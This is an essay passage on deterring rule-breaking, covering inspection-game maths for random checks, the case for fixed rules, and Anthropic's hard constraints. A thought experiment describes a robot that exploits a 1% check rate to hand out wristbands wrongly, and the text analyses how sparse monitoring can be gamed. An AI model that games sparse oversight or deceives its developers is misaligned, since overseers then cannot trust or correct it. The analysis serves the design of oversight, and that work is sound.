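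Secrecy helps even less when the trigger has to match a real danger. A password can be any string, but a weapons filter has to react to text about weapons, and a car's automatic brake has to react to things that look like obstacles, so outsiders can guess roughly what sets these off without seeing the rule. Hiding the exact threshold makes evasion slower, but someone trying to trigger the rule can use an extreme example.

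### Random checks

If outsiders know the rule, designers can still make its timing unpredictable. Game theorists study this as an *inspection game*, in which a defender decides how often to check and an attacker decides whether to risk it. Suppose an attacker gains 2 if nobody checks and loses 8 if somebody does. If the defender checks with probability *q*, an attack is worth

2(1 − *q*) − 8*q* = 2 − 10*q*.

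This is negative when *q* is above 0.2, so checking slightly more than 20% of the time makes an attacker lose on average. In general, if the attacker gains *g* from an unchecked attack and loses *l* from a checked one, the defender has to check with a probability above *g*/(*g* + *l*), which falls as the penalty *l* grows.

The defender also has to keep checking after the attacks stop. Suppose a check costs $1 and prevents a $20 loss if it catches an attack. If fewer than 5% of requests are attacks, checks cost more than they save on average, and the defender will be tempted to skip them. Attackers who expect this will come back. A fixed public rule that 25% of requests are checked, chosen at random, removes the temptation.

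Designers who are inspecting their own agent can go further and change its reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a robot that gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. A person checks the age of 1% of the guests. With a reward for selling drinks and a small penalty for mistakes, the robot gives everyone a wristband, because its average reward is then 0.99 per guest, against about 0.50 if it judges age by appearance. If the robot knew that a guest was under age, the designers would have to check more than half the time to make its expected reward for giving that guest a wristband negative. But effective disbelief can make the robot act as if a check were certain, so that it gives wristbands only to people it believes are adults, even though the real rate is still 1%.

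Nobody can redesign an outside attacker's reward in this way. The 20% figure also assumes that attackers know the odds and care about the penalty. Someone who gains 100 from success and loses 8 if caught will be deterred only if checks happen more than 92% of the time, and someone with nothing to lose will try however often checks happen. A person using an anonymous account may lose almost nothing when a request is blocked.

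Random checking is therefore unsuitable where a single miss would be intolerable. A 25% chance of a check would deter the attacker in the example, but anyone who attacked anyway would get past three times out of four. Every request for help with a biological weapon needs a check, because deterring most people is not enough. Random checks make more sense as an addition to a check on every request. For example, people could review in detail a sample of the requests that an automatic filter has passed.

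Randomising the response has a similar limitation. It suited Crafty's opening book because all the candidate moves were meant to be playable. An emergency brake that worked only most of the time would be harder to exploit, but also much more dangerous.

### The case for fixed rules

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, generally explains reasons rather than giving mechanical rules, because Anthropic wants the models to use judgement in situations that nobody foresaw. But it also includes a few "hard constraints" for especially high-stakes behaviour that Claude should never engage in. Anthropic says the advantages of such bright lines are that they are predictable, transparent and testable.

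A fixed rule is easier to test because each case has one right answer. If a model must never deceive its developers, a single deception is a failure, and the staff who investigate can more easily agree that they have a problem. If it may deceive them for a good enough reason, it can offer a reason every time, and the staff may disagree about whether anything went wrong.

Like trained refusals, hard constraints are not strictly override rules, because the planner takes them into account and can decline a task at the start if it would later require breaking one. But a hard constraint is only as dependable as the training behind it, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. A company that needs more certainty can add a classifier outside the model to enforce the same constraint.

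It is also hard to talk an agent out of a fixed rule. Suppose that for every person with a genuine reason to break a rule, a thousand others invent one. An agent that judges each case, accepts the genuine reason and rejects 99% of the false ones will still break the rule wrongly ten times for every time it does so rightly. Judging case by case is worthwhile only if the right exception does more than ten times as much good as each wrong one does harm. Attackers can make the ratio worse by inventing more reasons, just as they can make a rare false positive common by provoking it.

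An agent can check the reasons it receives, as Xiao's agents did when they compared a warning with official records. This works when the attacker can't change the source the agent checks. But a user who claims to need a dangerous recipe to save a city may offer nothing the agent can check in time, and a wrong answer could do irreversible harm. A rule that ignores the argument is easier to defend in such cases.

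The economist Thomas Schelling gave another reason for fixed rules in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up a choice. For example, a buyer might make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than a certain price for a house. If the seller knows about the bet, bargaining for more is pointless, because the buyer can no longer afford to give in. Similarly, if people know that no threat or story will make an agent break a rule, they have less reason to spend time trying.

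A commitment deters the other side only if they know about it, believe it and don't want the committed response. Schelling's seller gets nothing by refusing the buyer's price, but a pedestrian who steps in front of a car that always stops gets to cross. A firm commitment to refuse dangerous requests therefore discourages people who want the answer but helps people who want the refusal, such as malware authors trying to stop a scanner.

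An agent that ignores false reasons for breaking a rule will also ignore true ones, which limits the case for using fixed rules to resist persuasion. Anthropic acknowledges that bright lines can work badly in unforeseen situations or when a model follows them too rigidly. Keeping such rules few and narrow limits the situations in which this can happen. A fixed refusal is also easier to justify when it does little harm, as with most questions about weapons, than when somebody urgently needs the work done.

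A rule can be fixed for the agent while its developers remain free to change it. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is much too early for Anthropic to make the document hard to amend, but objects that it doesn't specify who is in charge of changes or who must approve them. This weakens the constitution as a commitment, because people who want a different rule can pressure the company instead of the model. But a user in a chat can't amend the document, so Anthropic can hold a rule fixed during conversations and correct it between versions, as Hyatt did when he edited Crafty's opening book between games.
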